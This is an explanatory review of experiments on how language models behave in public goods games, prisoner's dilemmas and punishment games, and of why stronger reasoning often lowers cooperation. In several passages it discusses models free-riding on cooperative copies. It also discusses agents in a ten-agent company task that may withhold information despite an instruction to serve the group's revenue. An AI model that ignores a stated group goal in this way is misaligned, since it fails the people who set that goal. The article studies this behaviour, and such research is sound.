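# Public-goods experiments with capable language models: why stronger reasoning does not reliably yield cooperation

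## The public goods game and the case where helping is free

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a private sum to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the group, regardless of who contributed. Economists have used the game for decades to study social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. Paying taxes and cutting carbon emissions are examples.

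More recently, researchers have put large language models into the same games. Companies now run these models as agents that work alongside one another, so it matters whether they contribute to shared work. In several experiments, the models that reason more contribute less. Contributing in these games lowers an agent's own payoff, but some capable models also held back in a related task where they could help a teammate without losing anything.

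### The payoffs

Suppose each of N players starts with an endowment e. Player i contributes an amount c_i and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor α and pays every player one Nth of the result. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player i's payoff as

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N), \qquad 1 < \alpha < N$$

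The first part, e − c_i, is what the player kept, and the rest is the player's share of the multiplied pool.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, use a version with four players. Each starts with 100 points and contributes all or none of them, and the pool is doubled and split equally among the four. If all four contribute, each ends with 200 points. If nobody contributes, each keeps 100. If three contribute, the pool of 300 becomes 600 and everyone gets 150, so the free-rider, who also kept 100, ends with 250. If only one contributes, the pool of 100 becomes 200 and everyone gets 50, so the contributor ends with 50 and the others with 150.

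| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player who keeps the points ends up with 50 more in every row, because each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor. This marginal return equals α/N, here 2/4 = 0.5. In general, contributing one more point changes the player's own payoff by α/N − 1 and the group's total by α − 1, so the player loses and the group gains whenever α is between 1 and N.

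The expression α/N − 1 does not depend on the other players' contributions, so it makes no difference what anyone expects them to do. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays at least as well as any other choice whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only one in this game is that nobody contributes, which leaves everyone with 100 points when they could have had 200.

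The size of the sacrifice varies between experiments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so when all seven share a pool, each token returns only about 0.23 to the contributor. Contributors lose much more per token than in the four-player game, so comparing raw contribution rates between the two would be misleading.

Some experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game. In Li and Shirado's version, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other, who receives 200. Both players end with 200 if both give and with 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300.

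The analysis so far covers a single round. When the same group plays repeatedly, a selfish player can have a reason to contribute, because contributing now may persuade others to contribute later. Knowing which round is last undermines that reason. A selfish player gains nothing by contributing in the last round, so has no reason to build goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If players don't know when the game will end, there is no known last round from which to start this reasoning.

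### When helping costs nothing

Much everyday cooperation involves no such sacrifice. Someone who forwards a document to a colleague, for example, still has the document. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests cooperation in such cases. Ten agents work in a fictional company, and each holds pieces of information that others need. An agent needs four specific pieces to complete a task, and the agent that submits the task receives the revenue. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy and pays nothing, and it can send as many messages as it likes in a turn.

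With r for the revenue from one task, agent i earns

$$R_i = r \times (\text{number of tasks agent } i \text{ submits})$$

This expression does not depend on what the agent sends to others. A lone contributor in the public goods game drops from 100 points to 50, but a sender here earns the same whether or not it shares. A purely selfish agent is therefore indifferent between sharing and withholding, and neither is dominant.

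The instruction should then determine what the agents do. Every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue, the sum of all the R_i, and to cooperate with the others. Sending a piece that a teammate has asked for serves that goal better than not sending it. Yadav and colleagues call the tension between the flat private payoff and the group instruction the "instruction-utility gap".

An agent is indifferent to helping only if it cares solely about its own revenue. The prompt shows every agent's revenue on a board, and an agent that wanted to finish ahead of the others would have a motive to withhold information from them. Over twenty rounds, an agent might also hold back pieces to bargain with later. The instruction contains neither motive, so both would have to come from the model.

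So a failure to cooperate means something different in each setting. In the public goods game, Li and Shirado give the model no goal, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately leave goals and norms out of their prompts, so the model has to supply its own aim. If that aim is to earn as many points as possible, keeping its 100 points is the correct choice in a one-shot game. The result is therefore informative about the model's default aim, but it is weak evidence that the model would disregard the group's interest if someone asked it to serve that interest.

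In the information task, an agent that understands a request and ignores it departs from a stated goal and earns nothing, which is harder to excuse. But a low team score does not by itself prove that this happened, since the agents may also have failed to ask for the right pieces of information or to submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore have software take over one side of the exchange at a time, to distinguish unwillingness from incompetence.

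### What people do

Human players fall between the extremes. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* pooled 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants and found that contributions opened at an average of 49% of the endowment, then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites a lower human average of 37.7% for linear public goods games, the standard kind in which every unit contributed brings the same return. The two figures are consistent, because a ten-round game that opens at 49% and loses 2.4 points a round averages about 38%. For one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, Affonso gives a cooperation rate of about 37%.

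Economists disagree about why contributions decline. Some think most people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do and cut back when others give less than expected. Others think many players start out confused about the payoffs and gradually learn that giving loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested these explanations against each other with 616 participants at a Swiss university, in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4. After each round, players in some groups saw only their own earnings, while players in other groups saw only what their groupmates had contributed. The decline in contributions was steeper by 1.7 percentage points per round among players who saw their earnings, which is what the learning explanation predicts.

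Burton-Chellew and West found that people initially contributed about 66% of the full amount in games with a marginal return above 1, where contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. An altruist and an egoist who understood the rules would both contribute everything, so this result makes it harder to interpret contributions as generosity.

Players are slow to work the game out because their payoffs depend mostly on what others do. In the four-player example, a player's payoff can fall anywhere from 50 to 250 points, and the player's own choice changes it by only 50, a quarter of that range. Burton-Chellew and West computed this share for each combination of group size and marginal return in their data, and found that contributions declined faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs.

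I don't expect a modern language model to be confused in the same way, since it can do the arithmetic from the rules alone.

A model that contributes half of its endowment matches the human average, but part of that average probably comes from players' mistakes, so the match is weak evidence about who is more generous.

Punishment raises contributions but can lower earnings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could pay to take money from one another. With punishment, average contributions rose from 73% to 80% of the endowment. Both levels are well above those in the standard game, perhaps because some groups could chat and some began with their money already in the pool. On a scale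 where 0 is what a group earns if it contributes nothing and 1 is what it earns if it contributes everything, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished. The effect varied widely by setting, from leaving groups 43% better off to leaving them 44% worse off. The best single predictor of whether punishment helped or hurt was whether players could communicate. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, people who could choose their group still moved towards groups that allowed sanctions.

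### How a language model plays

Li and Shirado present the game as a written prompt. It tells the model that it is in a group with three other participants, explains the doubling and the equal split, and offers "Option A" (contribute) and "Option B" (keep). It adds that everything else, including any future interaction, is uncertain. The prompt does not contain the words "cooperate" or "defect". A program searches the reply for the chosen option, and GPT-4o identifies the choice when the reply is more complicated. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Li and Shirado run each one-shot game 100 times and calculate the cooperation rate as the share of runs in which the model contributes.

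In these experiments, a model knows only what the researchers include in its prompt about earlier rounds. For repeated play, Li and Shirado give the model the previous round's choices and earnings, then ask it to choose again. In their sample message, the model was the only contributor, choosing Option A while the three others chose Option B, and it earned 50 points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include the rules, the agent's own record over the previous five rounds and anonymous data about the other agents in each prompt. The other agents' labels change every round so that no agent can single out a partner to repay. The model replies in a fixed format with one field for its reasoning and one for the number of tokens.

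These experiments usually rely on self-play, where every player in the group is the same model, as in each of Yadav and colleagues' ten-agent runs. Affonso also pairs different models with each other and with simple scripts such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. With self-play, researchers can see how a group of identical agents fares, but they can't easily separate a model's own willingness to give from its reaction to what the others gave.

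The model also earns no money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin paid their participants half a Swiss franc for every 20 units. A model's points are numbers in a text, and they affect its choice only to the extent that it treats them as something to pursue.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An ordinary model normally begins its answer at once, so it responds faster. In Li and Shirado's games, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took 25.89 seconds on average, while the company's ordinary model GPT-4o took 1.85. The boundary between the two kinds isn't sharp, because anyone can ask an ordinary model to think step by step, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' response format has every model give reasons before it names a contribution. Reasoning is also distinct from capability, which means general strength at tasks as measured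 by benchmarks or user ratings. A strong ordinary model can outperform a weak reasoning model.

### Why better reasoning might have helped

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a common assumption that better reasoning improves a model's performance on all tasks. Li and Shirado consider the more specific possibility that a model answering quickly might take the immediate gain from free-riding, while one that worked through the outcomes would contribute, because four contributors end with 200 points each and four free-riders with 100. One well-known but disputed study gave some reason to doubt this, as it found that people who decided faster contributed more.

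Each player gets 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if no one does, but a player still gains by keeping the points, whatever the others do. The comparison between 200 and 100 can guide a selfish player's choice only if that player can get the other three to contribute or believes they will reason in exactly the same way. In self-play that belief would be nearly true, but Li and Shirado's prompt mentions only "other participants" and doesn't tell the model that they are copies of it.

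Repeated games give more reason for optimism. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups of higher and lower intelligence and found that intelligence had a large positive effect on long-run cooperation. The effect was strong when defecting brought a short-run gain but a long-run loss. According to the review in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, the more intelligent groups cooperated no more than the others in the opening rounds but learned to reciprocate better as play went on. Their advantage was not significant when the game was less likely to continue. By analogy, a model that reasons better should do more for the group when it can expect to meet the same partners again, but there is little reason to expect this in a single round.

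The case for expecting more capable models to cooperate better is strongest where helping is free. An agent in Yadav and colleagues' company has no private gain to weigh against the group's, and a good policy is simple. The agent asks every holder for the missing pieces, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. A model better at following instructions and planning ahead should come closer to that policy than a weaker one.

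## The same model family with and without reasoning

Researchers can test how reasoning affects cooperation by giving a model the same game with and without reasoning. Li and Shirado come close to this in three experiments. They first asked an ordinary model to reason before it answered, then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same family, and finally put both kinds in the same groups.

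### Asking GPT-4o to reason

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played one round of the four-player game from the previous section. When it answered straight away, it contributed its 100 points in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then asked it to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, and repeated the request whenever the reply had the wrong number. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate dropped to a little under 40%. Longer chains did not bring it back up, and with fifteen steps it was 33%.

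In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and keeping, and compared the outcomes. Its last step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest". The prompt doesn't mention self-interest, so the model supplied that goal itself. One example can't establish how often GPT-4o reasoned this way.

Writing out the steps seems to have pushed GPT-4o towards keeping its points, not just made its answers more random. More random answers would have moved the cooperation rate towards 50%, but it was well below that, at 33% in 100 trials. Some of the drop may come from the format, since Li and Shirado required a structured reply for the step-by-step answers and used plain text elsewhere.

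Li and Shirado also tried a technique called reflection. After GPT-4o answered as usual, they told it: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation fell by 57.7% relative to the default, to about 41%.

The reflection result is weaker evidence, because asking the model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o almost always contributed at first, and there were only two options, so nearly any changed answer would count as a loss of cooperation. Asking the model to answer again without reflecting would have separated the effect of reflection from the effect of being asked twice.

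GPT-4o's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same throughout this experiment, so differences in training can't explain the drop. But GPT-4o was only prompted to write out its steps, and a reasoning model, which is trained extensively to do so, might reason better.

### Five families of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado compared models with and without reasoning from five families. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, as are the two Gemini models and the two DeepSeek models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, they compared the same model with extended thinking turned off and on.

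The table shows the number of trials out of 100 in which each version cooperated in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows the average gift in the dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
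| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50.0 → 9.9 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all fifteen comparisons, but the difference varied widely. Gemini contributed every time without reasoning and twice in 100 trials with it, while Claude's behavior barely changed.

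DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated, even though it has no reasoning mode. It contributed in only 23 trials of the public goods game and cooperated in only 3 trials of the prisoner's dilemma, which fits poorly with the view that models cooperate until they start to reason. Because R1 could hardly cooperate less, these two games reveal little about how reasoning changed the behavior of DeepSeek's model.

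V3 wasn't simply selfish, however, since it gave away almost half of its points in the dictator game, where the partner receives one point for each point given. It almost always refused to give in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the partner there receives two points for each point given. One possible reason is that V3 recognised the prisoner's dilemma and gave the textbook answer, though this experiment can't confirm that.

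Claude contributed in 99 out of 100 trials without extended thinking and 93 out of 100 with it. The drop is small but statistically significant at the 5% level. Claude's average gift in the dictator game also fell by almost nine points, so thinking did affect its choices, but it had little effect on whether Claude cooperated.

Claude and Qwen3-30B provide the best-controlled comparisons in this experiment, because the researchers changed only whether each model used extended thinking. Their results also differ the most. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude made 4 fewer cooperative choices out of 100 with extended thinking, while Qwen3-30B went from 100 to none. How much reasoning affects cooperation therefore depends on the model.

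Results from the dictator game also suggest that reasoning models don't purely maximise their own points. A player who cared only about its own points would give nothing, but o1 gave an average of 42 points and kept everything in only 16% of trials.

### Mixed results on punishment

Li and Shirado also ran three games about punishment. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the model refuses. The model states the lowest offer it would accept, and Li and Shirado treat a higher minimum as greater willingness to punish unfairness.

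In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. In third-party punishment, it has watched one participant take points from another. In both games, it can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table gives the average minimum offer, followed by the number of trials out of 100 in which the model paid to punish.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Ultimatum game | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
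|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

All five reasoning versions were less willing to punish a partner who had let them down. In the third-party and ultimatum games, the results differed by model family. The reasoning versions from OpenAI, Google and Qwen punished less, although the differences in the ultimatum game were weak for OpenAI and not significant for Google. The DeepSeek and Claude versions punished slightly more in the third-party game and demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game.

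Li and Shirado's conclusion that reasoning models favour individual rationality describes o1 better than R1. A player who cared only about its own points would never spend them to punish a stranger in a single game. R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, yet it spent points to punish the taker in all 100 trials of the third-party game.

A drop in punishment is also harder to interpret than a drop in contributions. Punishment lowered average earnings in Alsobay and colleagues' human experiments, so a model that punishes less isn't necessarily worse for its group.

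### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

A reasoning model that keeps its points might still be choosing well if it earns more overall. Li and Shirado tested this with groups of four agents, using all five possible mixes of GPT-4o and o1. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and each player received 100 new points every round. They ran each mix 100 times.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate, while groups of four o1 agents stayed at around 20%. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740.

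These totals make sense as gains over the points players received each round. A group that always contributes gains 400 points a round, or 4,000 over ten rounds, so the GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5%. If we include the 4,000 points each group received, the o1 groups finished with about 60% as many points as the GPT-4o groups.

Groups earned less in total the more o1 agents they contained. Within a mixed group, though, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20% of the time, and the payoff formula gives the expected first-round earnings at those rates:

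| Group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 |

An o1 agent does very well when it can free-ride on three GPT-4o agents, so someone who chose a model by comparing earnings within a mixed group would pick o1. But a group made up entirely of o1 agents earns the least.

The free-rider's advantage shrank over time. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o. In evenly split groups, the cooperation rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

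So o1's low rate didn't come from a fixed policy of defection. In preliminary one-shot trials, o1 also contributed somewhat more often when Li and Shirado gave it more points to start with, although a player earns more by keeping its points, however many it starts with.

Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat or how many rounds it would last, because they wanted to avoid the usual drop in cooperation near a known end. They were also concerned that the models' training data might have included the claim that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games. Without a known last round, even a selfish agent can have reason to contribute, which makes o1's behaviour harder to defend here than in a single game. But Li and Shirado told the models only after each round that there would be another, so the models had little basis for planning ahead. The experiment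 covers only one pair of models, so it's unclear whether Claude with extended thinking would have the same effect on a group.

### How well these comparisons isolate reasoning

Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by the same company share training data and architecture. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December. The assumption is reasonable, but a company may change how it trains models to behave between releases, and that could alter cooperation even if reasoning had no effect.

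In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three older models without reasoning to three newer ones with it, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. They acknowledge the same problem, which is that the two generations also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning.

De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns the most whatever the other player does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older ones, including the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash models that Li and Shirado used, were less reliable. An ordinary model's choice in a social dilemma may therefore partly reflect a misunderstanding of the payoffs, as some people's contributions do. If so, part of the drop in cooperation occurs because reasoning corrects that misunderstanding, and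 the ordinary versions were less generous than they looked.

GPT-4o's cooperation rate also depends heavily on the setting. It cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas but in only 42.9% of rounds in de Melo and colleagues' repeated version, where half of its opponents followed a strategy that exploits cooperation.

A further weakness is that Li and Shirado's prompts always listed cooperating or punishing as Option A. Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96 of 100 trials in all four games with two options. Some of its apparent generosity could be a preference for the first option, which reasoning may then have weakened. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

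Option order can't explain the whole pattern, though. DeepSeek-V3 mostly chose Option B in the cooperation games and Option A in the punishment games. The dictator game has no options to order, and all five families gave significantly less in that game with reasoning.

The prompt also specifies no goal and leaves it unclear whether the players will interact again. Never contributing, as R1 did, is correct if the goal is to earn points in a single game, but not necessarily if the goal is different or more games may follow. A change in cooperation could therefore come from a change in the goal the model infers or in how long it infers play will last.

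Other comparisons within model families are less consistent. Across a broader set of games, Affonso found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result, and that thinking made little difference to how much Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the same open models with and without written reasoning in much longer games. They ran seven models in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They prompted the agents to aim for long-term cumulative reward and gave them the probability of another round, typically 99%. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, and found that a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could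 see 80.

When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning, cooperation generally declined more slowly as the history grew. This supports Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning can reduce cooperation without any change in the model's training. But in the other ten combinations, models that reasoned in writing cooperated at least 95% of the time, regardless of the history's length. Those agents had an explicit long-term goal and good reason to expect another round, and Li and Shirado's prompt provides neither.

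### Recent models defect with or without reasoning

Li and Shirado tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The contrast between ordinary and reasoning models largely disappears in a more recent set of one-shot games. These games are the baseline in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies whether added rules, such as contracts, can bring about cooperation. In the baseline, models played four social dilemmas once each without such rules.

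Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a newer version of Qwen3-30B defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the set, was the exception. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that this differs from earlier findings, because models without reasoning now fail to cooperate too. However, their prompt gives the players a goal: "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game". In a one-shot public goods game or prisoner's dilemma, a model that defects is following this instruction correctly. The baseline therefore measures how reliably a model finds and plays the dominant strategy. It provides little evidence about what the same models would do if they had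 to choose their own aim, as in Li and Shirado's games.

GPT-4o's cooperation looks less admirable under this instruction. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it identified the action that always gave a higher payoff, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A model that makes this mistake scores as more cooperative than other models because it performs the task badly.

Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so the marginal return is 1.5/3 = 0.5, the same as in Li and Shirado's game. Yet GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game and about 20% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' game.

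The stated goal probably accounts for some of this difference, but Tewolde and colleagues also replaced the option names with neutral codes, let GPT-4o answer with a probability for each action, and asked it to think step by step. A similar request had already cut GPT-4o's cooperation to about a third in Li and Shirado's first experiment.

CoopEval counts Qwen3-30B as a model without reasoning, but still asked it to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. Only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off was told to give just its answer. So the evidence that recent models defect without reasoning comes mainly from that one model, in games where the prompt told it to maximise its own points.

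Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all of their models, including non-reasoning ones, on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. A model trained this way could already have learned that defecting earns more in these games and would not need to work it out again. Turning off its reasoning would then reveal little about how it would behave without that training.

They also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. GPT-4o died out, as we would expect from the advantage free-riders had in Li and Shirado's mixed groups. In the public goods game, GPT-4o had earned an average of 0.93 points, less than the 1 point a player can guarantee by keeping its endowment, while the other models earned between 1.03 and 1.04. Average earnings across the four games fell from 0.07 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect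 and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) repeated the one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiment with nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

They then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, where a player can expect its partner to make the same choice. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating as the best way to serve their own interests and rarely mentioned the total payoff. Kundu and colleagues also found that with more reasoning effort, models' choices came closer to those that a formal theory recommends for a self-interested player, given the similarity. In that setting, better reasoning about one's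 own payoff can favour cooperation.

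## Repeated games in which players can punish and reward

In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, GPT-4o could respond to a free-riding o1 only by contributing less. People can often also punish a free-rider, reward a contributor or leave for a better group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models all of these options in a 15-round game.

### The human experiment

The design comes from an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006, which Gürerk (2007) describes along with several follow-ups in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. Eighty-four people, in sets of 12, played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Each player had 20 units of money, and contributions were multiplied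 by 1.6. After seeing the contributions, members of the sanctioning group could pay one unit to take three from another member or to give another member one.

Only 36.9% of people chose the sanctioning group in the first round. Its members earned 38.1 units on average, compared with 44.4 in the other group, because they punished free-riders so heavily. But contributions rose in the sanctioning group and fell to zero in the other. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders outside it. By the last round, 92.9% of people had joined the sanctioning group, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average.

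Punishment seems to have mattered more than rewards. People handed out 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Those who received punishment tended to contribute more in the next round, while rewards had no significant effect. In one follow-up, Gürerk replaced the sanctioning group with one that allowed only rewards. Contributions there started fairly high but fell to low levels. A group with punishment alone did as well as the original sanctioning group.

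*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reported a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more in the last round, and in Oxford only 63.9% of people had joined it by then.

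### One round's payoff

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the endowment, the multiplier and the cost of sanctions, but replaced the 12 people with seven copies of one model. The copies could not communicate with each other.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 140 becomes 224 and each agent gets 32. Each agent also has another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions or keep. If they all keep these, each ends with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody had contributed.

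If one of the seven contributes nothing, the pool of 120 becomes 192, which pays everyone 27.4 tokens. The free-rider ends with 67.4 and the others with 47.4. If each of the six others then spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. Punishment can therefore make free-riding unprofitable. But every agent would still prefer to leave the punishing to the others, so punishment is also a kind of public good.

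A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each contributed token becomes 1.6. The average payoff per agent in a round is therefore

$$\bar{\pi} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}$$

where c̄ is the average contribution and p̄ is the average number of punishment tokens that each agent hands out.

This formula assumes that agents in both groups receive the second 20 tokens. A sample history in the prompts supports this, since it shows an agent in the sanction-free group with 20 tokens from the second stage. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, also wrote that agents who contributed nothing in that group received 40 tokens a round. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the second 20 tokens as an endowment for members of the sanctioning group. If only those members received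 them, agents would lose a lot by refusing to join.

The average payoffs show that agents in the sanction-free group also received the second 20 tokens. Agents running o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series, chose that group 72% of the time and earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round. Without the second 20 tokens there, they could not have averaged more than about 29. Lo Iacono and colleagues confirm that everyone received the extra tokens in the human version too. Joining the sanctioning group therefore costs no tokens, though it exposes an agent to punishment as well as rewards.

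### Ordinary models contribute more

The table shows results for four ordinary models and three reasoning models, one of which, o3-mini, ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
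| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
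| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare these averages with a human figure of 18.3 tokens, but that figure covers only people in the sanctioning group, and people outside it contributed 2.9. The comparison is reasonable for Llama, whose agents nearly always chose sanctions, but it exaggerates the gap between people and o1-mini.

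The models also changed in different ways over the 15 rounds:

- Contributions rose in the groups of ordinary models. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.
- o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group.
- At low and medium effort, o3-mini barely changed its contributions, which stayed near 10 tokens.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and free-riding.

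One o1-mini agent's history shows how a group can collapse. The agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but other agents punished it so heavily that, by its own account, its payoff was about −10.7. It then moved to the sanction-free group and started free-riding, which at first earned it more because others there were still contributing. By the tenth round the others were also contributing little or nothing, but the agent kept free-riding. Many people also had a bad first round under sanctions, yet most of them eventually joined the sanctioning group and contributed.

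At medium effort, o3-mini got stuck for a different reason. One agent gave 10 tokens in the first round as a compromise between its own interest and the group's. Its copies also gave 10, which it then cited as a reason to keep giving that amount. Each agent in such a group earns 46 tokens a round if nobody punishes, although 52 are available. In self-play, an arbitrary first choice can easily become a norm because every agent is likely to make the same one.

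### More effort raised o3-mini's contributions

Only the o3-mini results compare different amounts of reasoning in the same model, and they contradict the main finding. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6.

Payoffs fell at the same time, from 43.7 tokens at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high. Under the payoff formula, the extra contributions should have raised the average payoff by about 2 tokens between low and high effort, so punishment must account for the loss. The figures imply that each agent handed out roughly half a punishment token per round at low effort, a little over one at medium effort and more than two and a half at high effort. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if none had contributed or punished.

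The average also obscures how inconsistent o3-mini was at high reasoning effort. Agents gave 15 tokens or more in 65.7% of decisions but free-rode in another 29.5%. At low effort, no agent ever gave that much.

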